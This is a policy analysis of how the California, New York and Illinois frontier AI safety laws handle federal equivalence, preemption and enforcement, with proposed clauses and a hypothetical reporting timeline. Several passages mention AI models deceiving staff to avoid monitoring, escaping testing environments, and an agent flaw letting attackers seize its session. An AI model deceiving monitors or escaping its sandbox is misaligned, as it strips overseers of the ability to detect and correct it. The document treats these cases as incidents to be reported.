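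Making a federal breach a state violation protects California if the federal agency keeps its reporting rule but stops enforcing it, because the state's attorney general can still sue a large developer that fails to report. The provision also gives federal guidance legal force, because a developer that opts in to a designated guidance document must either follow it or withdraw and return to the 15-day duty.

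The clause covers only incident reporting. California requires developers' frameworks, reports on new models and summaries of internal risks whatever the federal government does. The office may also decline to designate any federal rule, in which case the state reporting duty applies in full.

Revocation is the weak point, because legislators set no deadline for it and did not require the office to check the federal rule at intervals. A designation is a regulation, so ending one normally requires California's rulemaking process, with a 45-day comment period and a legal review, unless the office can use the state's emergency procedure. A resident could ask a court to enforce the word "shall" in subdivision (j), but that would also take time. Officials may also hesitate because the act does not define "substantially equivalent". A federal reporting deadline of 20 days might meet that test,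 while one of 90 days seems very unlikely to.

The conditions also concern what the federal rule "imposes or states", so California could not base a revocation on a federal agency's failure to enforce its rule. The state would have to rely on suing individual developers, and the clause does not give it federal reports that would show who had filed late.

### New York's copies and the Illinois exit problem

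New York solved that last problem by requiring a developer that opts in to send the state's office a copy of each report the federal rule requires, at the same time as it sends the report to the federal government. New York can then see when reports stop or arrive late, even if no federal official is reading them. Section 1422(8) to (10) of its act otherwise follows the California clause closely, and also sets no deadline for revocation.

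The copying duty fails if a federal agency narrows its definition of an incident, because developers then have no federal report to copy for the incidents it drops, and New York's office receives nothing about them until it revokes the designation. Oregon's reviews of water projects lapsed in the same way when the projects no longer needed a federal permit. New York's office may be able to fix this without the legislature, by using its rulemaking power to set itself a revocation deadline or to require reports on incidents that the federal rule leaves out.

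Under section 17 of the Illinois act, titled "Interoperability", the emergency management agency "shall designate" qualifying federal rules on its website, without needing to issue a regulation. Its conditions are the strictest of the three laws. Besides equivalent incident reporting, the federal rule must require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements as strict as the state's or substantially equivalent.

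A developer that qualifies gets a much broader exemption in Illinois than in California or New York. To the extent that it meets the federal standards, it counts as complying with "this Act", not just the section on incidents. But the conditions do not expressly require the federal rule to make companies publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Illinois could argue that "to the extent" limits the exemption to duties that the federal rule also imposes. A developer could answer that legislators wrote "this Act" because they meant the exemption to cover the whole law.

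The larger flaw is in the Illinois rule for ending an exemption. In California and New York, a developer loses its exemption if the state revokes the designation. In Illinois, the exemption lasts "until the frontier developer declares the revocation of that intent", and only the developer can make that declaration. If the federal rule no longer qualifies, the agency's only express duty is to "issue updated guidance documents on its website". Read literally, the Illinois law could let a developer that opted in while the federal rule was strict keep its exemption after the federal government had gutted the rule.

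A court might not accept that reading. The exemption depends on meeting a "designated" federal rule, so Illinois could argue that taking the rule off its website ends both the designation and the exemption. That argument is reasonable and probably matches what legislators intended. But a developer's lawyers would surely point out that the other two states' laws expressly provide for this and Illinois's does not. The legislature could close this gap by adding "or the Agency withdraws the designation" after "until the frontier developer declares the revocation of that intent to the Agency". It has time, because there is not yet a federal rule for developers to opt in to.

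### No federal rule to accept yet

No state appears to have designated a federal rule. In August 2026, the California Office of Emergency Services' reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, linked to a portal for incident reports and risk summaries but listed no designated rule and no way to opt in to one. The New York and Illinois clauses do not take effect until January 2027.

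The states also have no suitable federal rule to designate. The federal early-access arrangement of June 2026 is voluntary and covers testing models before release, not reporting incidents afterwards. As late as 18 November, Newsom complained that Washington had failed to create any meaningful AI oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom is a political opponent of the president, but the absence of a binding federal reporting rule is not in dispute.

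Under the Illinois law, the agency "shall designate" at least one federal rule, but at first it will be unable to do so because no federal rule requires the independent audits needed to qualify. The sensible reading is that the duty begins when a qualifying rule exists. California's law uses "may", so its agency has no such duty.

### A loosened federal rule, day by day

Slow revocation can let developers keep relying on a federal rule after it has been weakened. Suppose that by 2028 the Commerce Department requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, California has designated this rule, and a developer has opted in. On 1 June, Commerce extends the deadline to 90 days. California's office studies the change, goes through its rulemaking process, and revokes the designation on 1 December, 183 days after the extension.

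On 1 July the developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's own 15-day rule would make the report due on 16 July. Under the loosened federal rule it is due 75 days later, on 29 September, and the developer counts as complying with California law until the office revokes the designation.

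New York would not have designated Commerce's rule, because a 15-day deadline is not substantially equivalent to 72 hours. Its own duty still applies, so the developer must report by 4 July. That is 87 days before the federal deadline and 12 days before California would have received a report under its own rule. New York's office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include California's office. Illinois would also require a report by 4 July if it had made no designation.

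| Rule the developer follows | Report due |
|---|---|
| Loosened federal rule, which California still accepts | 29 September |
| California's own 15-day rule, if the office had revoked the designation by 1 July | 16 July |
| New York's own 72-hour rule | 4 July |
| Loosened federal rule, if New York had designated it too and not revoked it | 29 September, with a copy to New York |

New York's help has two limits. Its act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A released model will almost always qualify, but one that a company is still testing in California may not, and a model that deceives its developer could well still be in testing. California also depends on New York choosing to share reports. It is less clear that California and Illinois could share reports with New York, because their laws let officials send them to the federal government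 and to "appropriate" state agencies without mentioning other states. All three legislatures could settle this by adding a sentence that authorises officials to share reports with any state that keeps them confidential.

If Commerce also dropped any special deadline for urgent cases, an opted-in developer could argue that it no longer owed California the 24-hour warning of imminent danger, because California puts that duty in the same section as the 15-day one. Other laws might still require a warning, but the AI statute would not clearly do so until the office acted.

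The other problem is that the act does not settle what a developer owes California for an incident discovered before revocation. Suppose the developer discovers a second incident on 1 October. The federal report is due on 30 December, but California's 15-day rule returns on 1 December, and 15 days from discovery ended on 16 October. The report might already be six weeks overdue, the developer might have 15 more days, or it might owe California nothing because it discovered the incident under the old arrangement.

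### Making the acceptance end by itself

A drafter can close most of this gap by tying the state's acceptance to a fixed version of the federal rule and ending it automatically:

> (a) A designation covers the federal rule only as it stood on the day of the designation.
>
> (b) If a later change to the federal rule allows more time for any report, or stops covering any kind of incident, the designation ends on the day the change takes effect. The office shall publish a notice within 10 days, but the designation ends whether or not it does so.
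>
> (c) If a developer has discovered but not reported an incident by that day, the report is due on the date this section would have set, or within three days if that date has passed.
>
> (d) A developer that relies on a designated rule shall send the office a copy of each federal report when filing it, and shall report to the office any incident that this section covers and the federal rule does not.

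In the invented case, this clause would have ended California's acceptance on 1 June without any official having to act. The report on the 1 July incident would then have been due on 16 July.

Companies could object that they would have to judge whether a federal amendment had ended the designation. The risk is small, because a developer that keeps reporting as it did before the change will rarely miss a state deadline. Clerical amendments also don't end the designation under paragraph (b). California's office could probably do much of this without new legislation, by writing a baseline date into the regulation that designates the federal rule.

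Paragraph (b) would not apply if a federal agency stopped enforcing a rule without changing it. The copies under paragraph (d) would let the state notice this, and its attorney general could then sue under the existing provision that makes a federal breach a state violation.

### Where California's law gives way

Under section 5 of California's SB 53, the act's duties are severable. The act also does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", or to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The New York and Illinois laws have severability provisions too, but no matching provisions on preemption or federal contracts.

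The preemption sentence changes little, because federal law would override state law anyway. But the phrase "to the extent" is useful because it limits a court to setting aside the duty that federal law displaces. It also fits the idea that the duty is suspended, not repealed, which matters if the federal law later ceases to apply.

The contract exception defers to the federal government more than the Constitution requires. Suppose a defence agency buys a special version of a model, and the contract forbids the developer to tell any outsider about failures in it. The developer could not obey both the contract and the duty to report to California, so the state duty would not apply. This would require no vote of Congress, federal regulation or public notice, and the public might never see the contract. The word "strictly" keeps the exception narrow, since a contract that only required an extra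 report to the federal government would not conflict with the state duty. But a developer that disliked a state duty could ask for a secrecy term, and an administration that disliked state AI laws might willingly agree.

A legislature that wants to respect genuine secrets could accept the conflict only where the federal agency certifies in writing that national security requires the contract term. It could also require the developer to tell the state that it is relying on the exception, without revealing the contract's contents.

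Section 22757.14 contains a less obvious link to federal law. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, aligning them with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress or an agency adopted a definition that covered only two or three companies, the department would have to decide whether copying it was consistent with those purposes. The risk is modest because the department can only recommend the change to the legislature.

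### Critics and supporters of the three laws

An equivalence clause protects the state's own standard, so its value depends on how good that standard is. Critics think these laws set a low one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the act provides "disclosure of intentions", while real safety would need verified compliance. It compares the act with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required audits and limited the release of dangerous models.

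Some of the criticism is about how California's law became so mild. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after tech industry lobbying. New York's law then moved towards California's.

California may be unable to act on some of the information it receives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a company breaks the law. The maximum penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

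Supporters answer that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed safety rules yet. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that regulating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people unprotected. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting developers to design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and letting officials check it. They call the law a critical first step, but want better assessment of models and fuller information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

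Supporters of the Illinois law focused more on federal inaction. Capitol News Illinois quotes Pritzker as saying at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three overlapping state laws as a de facto national standard.

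The critics are right that these laws would be a poor fallback for a strong federal law. If Congress required safety tests with pass marks and later repealed them, the states would be left with reports on whatever tests the companies chose to run. The laws come much closer to being an adequate fallback for incident reporting. A duty to report within 72 hours, backed by a million-dollar penalty, is a substantive requirement, and its main defect is the narrow definition of an incident.

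That definition already looks dated. Newsom's November announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If nobody was hurt, most of these would probably fall outside all three laws. California's office must publish its first yearly summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and that first official count should show how little the definition covers.

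The debate in California is now about how much to add to its rules. In August 2026, even OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom signed an executive order asking for recommendations, and the resulting report came out with the November announcement. It proposes baseline standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent testing throughout a model's life, and wider incident reporting. Under its proposals, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

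Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California's two audit bills do not require any developer to be audited: SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029. Most new California bills take effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature votes to speed them up.

If legislators widen the definition of an incident or shorten the deadline, they will not need to amend the equivalence clause, because section 22757.13(h) compares the federal rule with the section's current requirements. A designated federal rule could then stop qualifying, and the office would have to revoke the designation. If the legislature instead gave developers 90 days to report, a federal rule with a 90-day deadline would qualify.

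## Writing a federal law so that state duties return if it is weakened

California can go back to its own reporting rule because no federal law stops it. If Congress preempted the state frontier laws, no wording in a state statute could undo that, and the drafters of the federal law would decide whether the state duties came back.

Congress could let a federal law override state laws only for a fixed period, or only while the federal duties stay strong. If the federal law sets only minimum standards, state duties don't need to be restored, because the state laws never stop applying. The main bipartisan proposals of 2026 would all have overridden state frontier AI laws, and only one set a clear end date for the override.

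### The House draft of June 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn most of the California, New York and Illinois duties into federal ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire licensed private auditors, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

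Section 121 would bar states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. They would also keep laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and privacy statutes, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits over defective products. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the three frontier laws as "federalized", and lists a California law on training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content as preempted.

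This preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would likely survive, but that the outcome is less clear for one that requires changes to a model's training or design before release. A state could argue that requiring companies to report incidents after release regulates deployment. The preemption would last three years, and a court might well take longer than that to settle the question.

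The draft's federal duties are stricter than the state ones in some ways and looser in others. The draft would replace New York and Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a 15-day one. Its definition of an incident does not require anyone to have been hurt, so it could cover a theft of model weights that the state laws miss, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers.

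State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and audits, and could sue over violations. Trahan's office presents this as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". It would help if the Justice Department declined to sue, but not if the Commerce Department loosened the rules, because the Secretary could update key definitions by regulation and the states would then be enforcing the looser version.

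The draft also makes no provision for a funding shortfall. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with the $15 million CAISI receives now, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. If the act passed in mid-2027, the preemption would also continue beyond the final authorised year.

Preemption would end three years after the act became law. Trahan's office says this would force Congress to stay engaged. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. If Congress did nothing, developers would lose their federal duties at about the same time as the states regained their powers.

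If the federal law were weakened, state duties could return in California, New York and Illinois, provided those states had kept their laws on the books. The other 47 states would have no such laws to return to. Under *Tua*, the insolvency case, a displaced state law resumes without a new vote. A developer could still point to the draft's ban on "continuing in effect" a state law and argue that the old statutes had ended. One sentence stating that the act suspends state laws without repealing them would remove most of that risk.

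Within the three years, nothing the federal government did would bring the state laws back early. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

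### The July bill and the Senate talks

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns the frontier model part of their draft into a formal bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and has not advanced since. The bill is tougher than the draft. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which include stolen weights and deceptive models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state agency has under the three frontier laws.

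The new preemption clause preempts state law by subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target and mentions no sunset.

Without an end date, it matters more whether the federal duties would operate, and several depend on one official. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, but only from a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one. If the Under Secretary never licensed an auditor, that duty would never start, and states still could not require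 such audits themselves. A simpler yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework would not need a licensed auditor.

State attorneys general also depend on the Under Secretary, because they could sue only after opting in under regulations that the Under Secretary would have to write. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for its main regulations, and a court can order an agency to meet a deadline, but getting that order takes time.

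Even an attorney general who had opted in could be kept from pursuing a case. If the US attorney general sued a developer first, no state could sue it over the same violations while that case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The hold would lift if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, but a weak settlement might well count as binding. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and settle on lenient terms. Congress could prevent this by ending the hold after a fixed period, such as six months, and letting states object to a settlement.

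In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading Senate talks on a separate bill. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

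Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Secretary of Commerce might gain the power to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had published no text, so people outside the talks could not tell whether the bill's preemption of state law would have a time limit. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go.

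A federal duty to prevent catastrophe would be stronger than anything in the state frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure. It would also make it harder to define when state duties should return, because an agency could repeal every specific testing rule under it and still argue that the general duty kept federal regulation in force.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which gives supporters of state laws another chance to ask for conditions.

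### Federal laws that already tie preemption to federal action

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress amended it in June 2016, preemption applies chemical by chemical. A state may restrict a substance that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not examined. Once the EPA publishes the scope of its risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on the uses under review. This pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or its legal deadline passes, normally about three years later. The agency therefore can't block states indefinitely by leaving an evaluation unfinished.

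If the EPA then restricts the chemical or finds that it presents no unreasonable risk, states generally lose the power to restrict the same uses. Congress made exceptions for older state laws and for state rules identical to the federal one, and it let states apply for waivers.

The pause would suit AI quite well. Congress could bar states from requiring audits for 18 months while Commerce set up its licensing system, and let states require them if Commerce missed that deadline. The rest of the chemical law is a riskier model. A federal finding that a chemical is safe blocks state action as firmly as a federal restriction does, so under a similar AI law, an administration hostile to regulation could preempt state law by declaring models safe. Congress also did not expressly address what happens if the EPA restricts a chemical and later relaxes the restriction.

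Workplace safety law deals with repeal better. Under section 18 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state may regulate any safety issue on which "no standard is in effect". The vehicle safety statute has a similar rule. Where a federal standard exists, the state needs a plan that the Labor Department has approved as at least as effective as the federal program. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico have plans that cover private employers. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down Illinois's licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers because a federal standard covered their training and the state had no approved plan.

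When Congress cancelled the federal ergonomics standard in March 2001, states could again regulate injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act, which it later used against California's vehicle waivers. More than twenty years after the repeal, New York, which has no federally approved workplace safety plan for private employers, passed a law requiring large warehouses to reduce such injuries. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act also imposes a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised deadly hazards. That duty stayed in force throughout, but it does not displace state rules because it is not a "standard". An AI statute with a broad duty of care needs the same distinction between that duty and the standards that displace state rules.

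A federal rule can also weaken through neglect. Most federal limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from 1971, and the Labor Department has never updated them. Because they are still in effect, a state without a federally approved plan cannot set stricter ones for private employers. If Congress used the words "in effect" in an AI statute, an obsolete or unenforced federal rule could likewise block stricter state rules.

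A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, so Congress does not have to define when the federal rule has become too weak. The federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, but about 30 states have set higher ones. A floor is the simplest protection against rollback, and conditional preemption is worth drafting mainly when a floor cannot get enough votes.

### A conditional preemption clause for AI

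Suppose that Congress insists on a ceiling, with federal duties like those in the FRONTIER Act. The preemption section could be written as follows:

A federal AI safety law can suspend state duties instead of repealing them, so that states can enforce them again if the federal duty is weakened. While a federal duty is in operation, no state could enforce its own duty on the same subject against a developer that the federal duty covers. Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports would be separate subjects, and a general duty of care would not count as a federal duty. A federal duty would be in operation only while it requires at least as much of those developers as it did when the law was passed, the agency's latest count shows that it answered at least nine in ten filings under that duty within 60 days, and Congress has provided at least $60 million for the agency's work under the law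 in the current fiscal year. The count would be due every 1 March and 1 September and would cover filings received in the last completed half-year. States could pass or amend their own duties at any time, and could enforce them from 60 days after any of the three conditions fails until 180 days after all three are met again.

The $60 million figure is invented and falls between CAISI's present budget and the sum in the June draft. Paragraph (a) limits the preemption to developers that the federal duty covers, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds by regulation. If higher thresholds freed a company from federal duties, a state could regulate it at once, and nothing would change for the other companies.

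Suppose the act passes on 1 July 2027 and one of three things happens on 1 February 2029. The table compares the clause with a bare three-year sunset.

| Event on 1 February 2029 | States may enforce under the clause from | States may enforce under the sunset from |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce extends the incident deadline from 72 hours to 30 days | 2 April 2029 | 1 July 2030 |
| The agency stops answering incident reports | 31 October 2029 | 1 July 2030 |
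| Congress cuts the agency's budget to $15 million | 2 April 2029 | 1 July 2030 |

The longer deadline and the unanswered reports would bring back only the states' duties on incidents, while the budget cut would also bring back their duties on frameworks and audits.

**Repeal.** If Commerce repealed its incident rule, the dates would be the same as for the longer deadline. If Congress repealed the whole act, the preemption would end too. The worst case is that a later Congress deletes the federal duties and paragraph (b) but keeps the ban, which no clause can prevent. The states could still argue that the act was now only an order to them not to legislate, which the Supreme Court does not allow.

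A clause in the federal law could revive state duties when the agency answers too few developer reports on time. This test takes about nine months to expose an agency that has stopped enforcing the law, and an agency could pass it by sending every developer a form letter. The test could also revive state laws by accident when developers file few reports. If they file five in six months, one late answer lowers the on-time share to 80%, which is enough to trigger the clause. The clause should therefore excuse one or two late answers in each period.

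It would also help to let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties from the first day, as both House texts were meant to do, without waiting for a federal official to issue regulations. They could then act during the nine months.

**Loss of funding.** The budget condition is easy to check because appropriations are public. Congress often funds agencies through temporary measures for the first months of a fiscal year, so the test should use the yearly rate of that funding. The test would not detect a president dismissing the agency's staff or refusing to spend the money, though the unanswered reports would reveal that later. Developer fees would replace little of the lost funding, since those in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of running the register of large developers.

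Someone has to decide whether a condition has failed. A federal agency is poorly placed to judge whether it has neglected its own duties. Congress cannot give the decision to the Government Accountability Office, because Congress can remove the office's head, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office could still check and publish the agency's figures. A state or developer could then ask a single court, named in the law, to rule by a set deadline.

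### The European Union's single rule

The European Union's AI Act goes further towards a single rule than any of the American bills. It is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. According to its opening recital, national governments may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

The authorised exceptions are narrow. Member states may give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, and may restrict police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more tightly than the act does. The act does not cover national security. Under the EU treaties, a government can also ask the European Commission to approve a stricter national measure, but a new measure must be based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment. If the Commission does not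 answer within its deadline, normally six months, the measure counts as approved.

Italy's national AI law, passed in September 2025, shows how little room the EU's AI Act leaves member states. It made the harmful spreading of deepfakes a crime and set rules for AI in medicine and the professions, but by its own terms it created no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the act.

In 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending law also gave generative AI systems already on the market a few extra months to label their output, and banned AI tools for making sexual images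 of people without their consent.

The postponement did not affect the duties most similar to those in the American frontier AI laws. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

Member states had no fallback rule for high-risk systems. A company could have challenged a national law that applied the postponed duties from the original date, because that law would have restricted the marketing of AI systems in a way the act did not permit. Governments could still strengthen workers' rights, set conditions on the AI that their own agencies bought, and apply general criminal law.

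They could also enforce other EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions about people and requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data. EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software. The AI Act's own bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a new directive that makes software producers liable for damage from defective products. None of these laws requires a developer to test a high-risk system before selling it, as the postponed rules would have.

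The EU's arrangement usefully prevents national governments from weakening the act on their own territory. But when the EU itself decided on a delay, it applied in every member state at once. An American statute that set a permanent, unconditional ceiling on state rules would put the states in the same position.

### The industry's case for certainty

Companies want a single national rule so that they can plan. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, his office promised developers "clear rules of the road". *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, reports that supporters argue consistent national standards are better for innovation.

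Conditions reduce that certainty. Under the clause above, a spending bill in Washington could revive three sets of state duties within 60 days. A developer would need staff who knew the dormant state laws, and those laws might have changed since anyone last applied them. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a condition had failed. A rule that may switch off is also less useful to a start-up deciding whether to build a frontier model.

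When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, the Commission first proposed that they take effect once technical standards were ready, or by set dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, so that companies would know when to comply.

A sunset provides certainty only until its fixed date. Nobody can know in 2027 whether Congress will renew a preemption clause in 2030. A permanent ceiling doesn't guarantee stable rules either, because each new administration can rewrite the regulations beneath it. The AI reporting duties Biden imposed, for example, lasted less than 15 months.

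The burden on developers would be modest, at least for reporting. The federal duties would largely copy the state ones, so a developer that kept following the original federal law would already meet most of the revived state duties. Companies would also have a reason to defend the federal agency's budget, since a well-funded agency would keep the state laws suspended.

The industry's objection is stronger for duties that affect how a company trains a model or when it may release one. A developer cannot redesign a training run in 60 days, so those duties should return after a longer notice period, perhaps a year.

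Congress could meet much of the rest of the objection by limiting the duties that return. If a condition failed, each state could enforce the federal duties exactly as they stood on the day the act became law, and nothing stricter. Developers would then face one familiar text, enforced by several states, and the dormant state laws could not diverge. States would give up the power to improve on that text while the preemption section lasted, and the text would become outdated. Even with that loss, a state would be better off than under either House text, which would have made it wait for a set date or for a federal official to act.

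## Giving the fallback rule an agency that can enforce it

When a federal rule lapses and a state duty takes its place, developers start sending reports to officials who may not be able to use them. A developer might tell a state that one of its models deceived the staff who monitor it, and that engineers have fixed the problem. Judging whether the fix is believable takes technical skill, time and probably records that the developer has not sent. A federal agency might already have tested the model and seen similar cases at other companies. A new state office has no such experience and may have very few staff.

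### What the three state enforcers have

California splits the work between its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and its attorney general, who can sue. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's 2026-27 budget requests for SB 53: two positions and $618,000 for the emergency office, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the attorney general's department, or about $2.8 million in total for the first year. For comparison, the emergency office has 1,914 positions, and the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* accepted both AI requests unchanged.

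The analysis of SB 53 that legislators saw left out the emergency office's costs, because late amendments had changed the bill. The attorney general's department, where the AI lawyers work, expected to spend $34 million in 2025-26 on legal fights with the federal government, about 15 times the AI request. Federal attacks on state laws therefore also take up the time of lawyers who would enforce those laws.

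More staff would not solve everything. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a risk, even a substantial one it has found in a model already in use.

The public will not know how many incident reports California has received until the emergency office publishes its first yearly summary. The attorney general must also begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's first summary is due a year later.

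New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which the Department of Financial Services supports. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce AI safety laws, and the unit was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

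The department has built a technical team before. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, told legislators that under her leadership it had tripled its virtual-currency staff and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). But the department licenses and examines virtual-currency companies, whereas the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a developer or test a model.

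New York's best idea is to make large frontier developers pay for the office. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended act, charges them "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000. That is less than 0.1% of its revenue, since a large developer by definition has revenue of more than $500 million. A developer that does not pay can owe the missing amount plus a penalty of the same size.

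The fee protects the office from state budget shortfalls better than California's general tax revenue does, though legislators still control how much the department may spend. The act does not say whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else, and the word "administering" may not cover the attorney general's new unit, which will bring the lawsuits.

Illinois also charges large developers a share of its agency's costs. Once outside audits begin in 2028, the state will give its attorney general the auditors' findings as a starting point.

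### What a state could not replace if federal testing stopped

CAISI, the federal testing body, has a $15 million budget, about five times what California requested for SB 53. Its funding is probably the easiest part of CAISI to replace.

The hardest part is getting access to classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and federal law keeps that secret. CAISI can turn to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, but a state can do so only if a federal agency sponsors security clearances for its employees, which a hostile administration could refuse to do. One of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, is in California, but the federal government owns it.

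States would also lose the access that developers give voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 letting the federal testers examine their models before and after release. In 2025 the testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. No state has a similar agreement or a law that requires one, and a developer might not want to open its systems to an office that could later sue it.

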